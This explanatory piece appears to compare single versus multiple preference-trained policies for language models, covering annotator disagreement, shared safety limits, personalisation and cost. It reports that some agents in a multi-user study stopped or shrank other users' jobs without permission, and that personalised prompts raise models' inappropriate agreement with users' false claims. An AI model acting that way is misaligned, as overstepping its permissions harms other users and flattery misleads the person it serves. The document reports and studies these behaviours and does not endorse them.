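Two annotators may choose different answers to the same prompt because they want different things, because they understood the prompt differently, or because one of them missed a mistake. A second policy helps only if they want different things and that difference extends to other prompts.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand to find out why annotators disagreed. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

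| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
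| Refusals: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. The shares are also approximate, since the three researchers who labelled the causes agreed only moderately.

When a task is unclear, the model should ask a clarifying question. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server does, and the other showed a command line and waited for input. Both readings are reasonable, and the same user might mean either one at different times, so a policy trained to favour one reading would often be wrong even for the people who chose it. The technical depth people want also depends partly on the question, since a doctor who wants a detailed answer about medicine may want a simple one about tax.

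One shared policy is the better choice when annotators disagree because some of them overlooked mistakes. The remedy is better checking, since a separate policy for people who overlook mistakes would serve nobody. A shared policy also suits disagreements about refusals, which are mostly about where the developer should set its limits. Few developers would leave that decision to each user.

Differences over length, format and taste are the best case for several policies, and they are also the most common causes of disagreement. But these preferences may depend on the occasion, since the same person may want a short answer on a phone and a long one at a desk. Zhang and colleagues showed that most disagreement isn't error, but because they looked at each prompt separately, they couldn't show that the same people would disagree in the same way next week.

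A developer who wants a model to ask clarifying questions also has to know when it should ask them, and ordinary reward models don't help with this. On MultiPref, a reward model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 80% chance of winning when annotators disagreed and 79% when they agreed. Reward models that predict a range of rewards did better. Given one strongly disputed pair of responses and one other pair, the best of them identified the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.

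When a language model graded responses to unclear prompts out of 10, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.5 and clarifying questions averaged 6.9. Training on such grades will make a model even less likely to ask. Covering several readings is fine when each takes a sentence, but asking is better when a wrong guess would waste an hour of work.

### Outcomes that people share

One panicking speaker can get a warm reply while another gets a blunt one. But in many decisions, giving one person their favourite arrangement changes what the others can have. If four friends book a house together, for example, their shares have to add up to the total price.

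*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed to get their changes into shared software before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked whoever lost theirs.

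| Setting | Claude Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the budget setting, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run.

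All the agents in a team used the same model, so this did not test different policies. The losses came from dividing the work among agents that each served one user. Separate policies probably would not make coordination easier.

The gap closed when the agents received common instructions. In the clinic, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, both above the single agent, when every agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. In the software setting, a lead agent and a common order of priorities raised the result to 97%. So users who share a resource can still have their own agents, but somebody has to decide the priorities first, and those priorities are a single policy for everyone.

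A set of policies can show what each group would choose, but the people responsible still have to pick the rule for combining the groups' wishes.

### Limits for every user

A shared policy is the better choice for requests that should get the same treatment whoever makes them. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, forbids meaningful help with bioweapons attacks, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also ranks safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness for all current Claude models. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to follow instructions from users and developers except in certain categories that require a refusal or a safe alternative. If users could choose a policy without these limits, those most eager to choose it would often be the people the limits are meant to stop.

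This is a good argument for shared limits, but a set of policies can have them too. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers. The model provider blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material. The provider, or a company that builds a product on the model, can then add its own restrictions and requirements. Users choose whatever they like within those bounds, and no tier can override the one above it.

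One way to build a limit into training is to subtract the same penalty from every member's reward. Let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if a response breaks a common rule and 0 otherwise. Member $k$ then learns from

$$r_k(x,y)-\lambda\,v(x,y)$$

If $\lambda$ is 1 and the weight on drift, $\beta$, is 0.1, the penalty divides the odds of a forbidden response by about 22,000. But a member whose reward favours the forbidden response by 2 points would still give it almost every time. The penalty therefore has to exceed the largest amount by which any member's reward favours a forbidden response, or the developer has to filter the finished responses separately.

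Removing extreme policies from a calibrated set is a useful extra check. It can't replace explicit rules, because a policy can match most people's preferences on almost every prompt and still give dangerous answers to a few rare ones.

Neither method determines where the limits should be. Annotators also disagree about refusals, so any shared limit will go against what some of them prefer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that matching annotators' shares may be the wrong aim on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful and that answers that look neutral can still frame the question in a biased way.

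### Policies that tell people what they want to hear

A policy that suits a user's tastes may also reinforce their mistaken beliefs. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues warn that personalised models could strengthen people's biases, divide societies into groups with separate sources of information, and help malicious users produce abuse or targeted disinformation. They wrote in early 2023, before companies had widely released such models, and argued largely by analogy with social media and recommender systems.

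*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 3,298 messages written to invite a model to agree with a user. Agreement counted as inappropriate only if the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised the rate, even when the persona was somebody else's. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly.

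The details of a user's profile may matter less than expected. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 58% of cases of excessive agreement were generic, meaning at least three-quarters of the user profiles led to it on the same question. Only 5.5% were specific to a few profiles.

These experiments put personal information into a model's prompt, so they are evidence against one common way of personalising a single model, not against trained sets of policies. A policy that thousands of people share can't echo one user's opinions as closely as a model that has read them, which is partly why Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their sets small. Users who can only choose from a finished set also can't train a policy to write abuse, as someone might if the system learned from each user's feedback.

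Even a small set of policies can divide people. Two policies, one for each side of a political dispute, would give each side its own version of events. What the policies differ about matters more than how many there are. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for its models, a model may adjust its tone to fit the context without being asked, but it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly requests it. This distinction is sensible, and a developer could apply it to a set by letting the policies differ in style but requiring them to give the same facts.

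Training labels can also teach a model to agree too readily, whether there is one policy or several. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined cases where a user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, it was the more agreeable one 2 points less often. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own questions, which may make them more forgiving of flattery. If so, learning separate policies from their votes would be riskier than learning them from annotators who judge answers to other people's prompts.

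A single policy isn't neutral. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues point out that five contractors supplied half the labels in one early project, and about 20 people supplied 80% in another. They call this implicit personalisation, because everybody gets a model that suits a few contractors. They also worry that millions of people who use the same model for writing will start to write alike.

### The cost of more policies

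Dividing the labels among groups gives each group's reward model less to learn from. Suppose a group supplied $n_g$ of the $n$ labels on a warm and a blunt reply. The pooled estimate of the reward gap uses all the labels, but it differs from the group's true gap by some amount $\delta$. The group's own estimate has no such bias, but it is noisier. If about 73% of choices favour the warm reply, each estimate has a variance of roughly 5 divided by the number of labels, so the group's own estimate is more accurate on average only if

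$$\delta^2 > 5\left(\frac{1}{n_g}-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

When a group supplies 10 of 100 labels, its own model is worth having only if $\delta$ exceeds 0.67. If the pooled fit predicts that 73% prefer warmth, the group's true rate must be below about 58% or above about 84%. With 100 labels out of 1,000, those limits narrow to 69% and 77%. A small group with opposite tastes therefore benefits from its own model after very few labels, but one with mildly unusual tastes is better off in the pool until it supplies more. Sharing most of a model between groups reduces the problem of having few labels, because the shared part is trained on everyone's labels.

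One shared policy also needs fewer computing resources. Eight 7-billion-parameter models take up about 112 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for one. A linear reward head for such a model has only about 4,000 parameters, so a thousand heads take up about 8 megabytes. POPL changes only the last layer of such a model, which took Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues less than an hour on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. By contrast, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues cite an early RLHF project whose model took 320 days of processor time to train.

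That comparison understates the computation POPL needs, because the hour covers learning a set of reward functions but not training any policies to write responses. A developer could train a full policy for each reward function, but that would bring back most of the computation saved. Alternatively, one model could write several candidates and the user's reward head could pick the best, but with 16 candidates, each answer takes about 16 times as much computation to generate. The running time of the staged procedure for calibrated sets grows in proportion to the size of the set. Somebody also has to test every policy before release.

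### One model with instructions

The most practical alternative to training a set of policies is to tell one capable model what the user wants. This needs no training or extra labels, and it works for a new user at once. The user can change the instruction whenever their needs change, and nobody has to guess which group the user belongs to.

Developers already work this way. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users keep the default style or choose one of six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. The choice doesn't change what the system can do or which safety rules it follows. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for quick advice before a big presentation. In the Efficient style, ChatGPT advises picking one core message and repeating it at the beginning, middle and end, while in the Friendly style it suggests two slow breaths and eye contact with someone friendly.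 The panicking speakers could get their blunt and warm replies by choosing different styles.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. Warmth has three levels. If the other settings do too, the two menus together allow 567 combinations, more than anyone would want to train as separate policies. Users can also write custom instructions and let the system remember things about them. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* recommends that people who build their own agents define the personality in the prompt, and compares this to ChatGPT's built-in styles. Anthropic has used prompts in a similar way. Lawfare quotes an instruction for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, to always leave out bullet points, headers and bold text if the user asks.

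Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped responses and miss subtle differences between groups. Models have improved a great deal since they wrote in 2025, but some of the problem doesn't depend on ability. A user who writes "Keep it short" has stated a preference, while one who writes "I'm a retired teacher from Ohio" leaves the model to guess what they want, and a stereotype may be its best guess. In a review of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani still warn that a model can respond strongly to a demographic label without reflecting what people in that group prefer. The objection is therefore much stronger when a prompt describes a group than when it states a preference.

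Other recent evidence is mixed. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), researchers told models to act like human participants in a learning experiment. The instruction barely changed how humanlike their choices looked, and its effects varied between models. But an instruction to behave like people in general is vaguer than anything a user would put in their settings.

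Prompting did better for building a set. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, gave one model many invented profiles and recorded how it answered survey questions under each. They then chose a small, weighted group of profiles whose combined answers matched those of the real population. On new questions from 14 rounds of an American opinion survey, this improved on ordinary prompting by 41% and cost about 80 cents per survey. The profiles didn't have to resemble real respondents, because the weights came from real survey results. A developer can therefore have a set without training several models, at least when the questions are multiple-choice and the aim is to match a population rather than to suit a particular user.

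People can often recognise a good answer without being able to describe it, which was the original reason for using RLHF and is a better argument against relying on prompting. A user who can't explain why one speech sounds better than another can still choose between them, and several such choices may identify a policy that no instruction would have produced. Fine-tuning beat prompting in the PRISM-X experiment, but mostly by capturing shared tastes, and the experiment used Llama models from 2024. It doesn't show that a set of trained policies would beat a current model with good instructions.

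### Conditions for each approach

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People read the prompt in different ways | One policy that asks, or covers each reading | The same user may mean something else next time |
| One decision applies to several people | One policy, with an explicit rule for combining preferences | Users can't each have their favourite outcome |
| People disagree about facts or safety | Common rules for every policy | A choice would let users avoid corrections and limits |
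| Users can say what they want | One model with settings or instructions | It costs little and users can change it at any time |
| A group has few labels and mildly unusual tastes | One policy, or a set that shares most of its parameters | The group's own model would be too noisy |
| Users recognise what they like but can't describe it | A small trained set | Their choices give information that instructions lack |

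The last row also requires tastes that carry over from one prompt to the next and a selection accurate enough to beat a good compromise. A writing assistant that someone uses every day could meet both conditions, because tastes in prose are hard to put into words and each draft the user accepts or rejects provides another comparison. A chatbot that answers one question about a train timetable meets neither condition.
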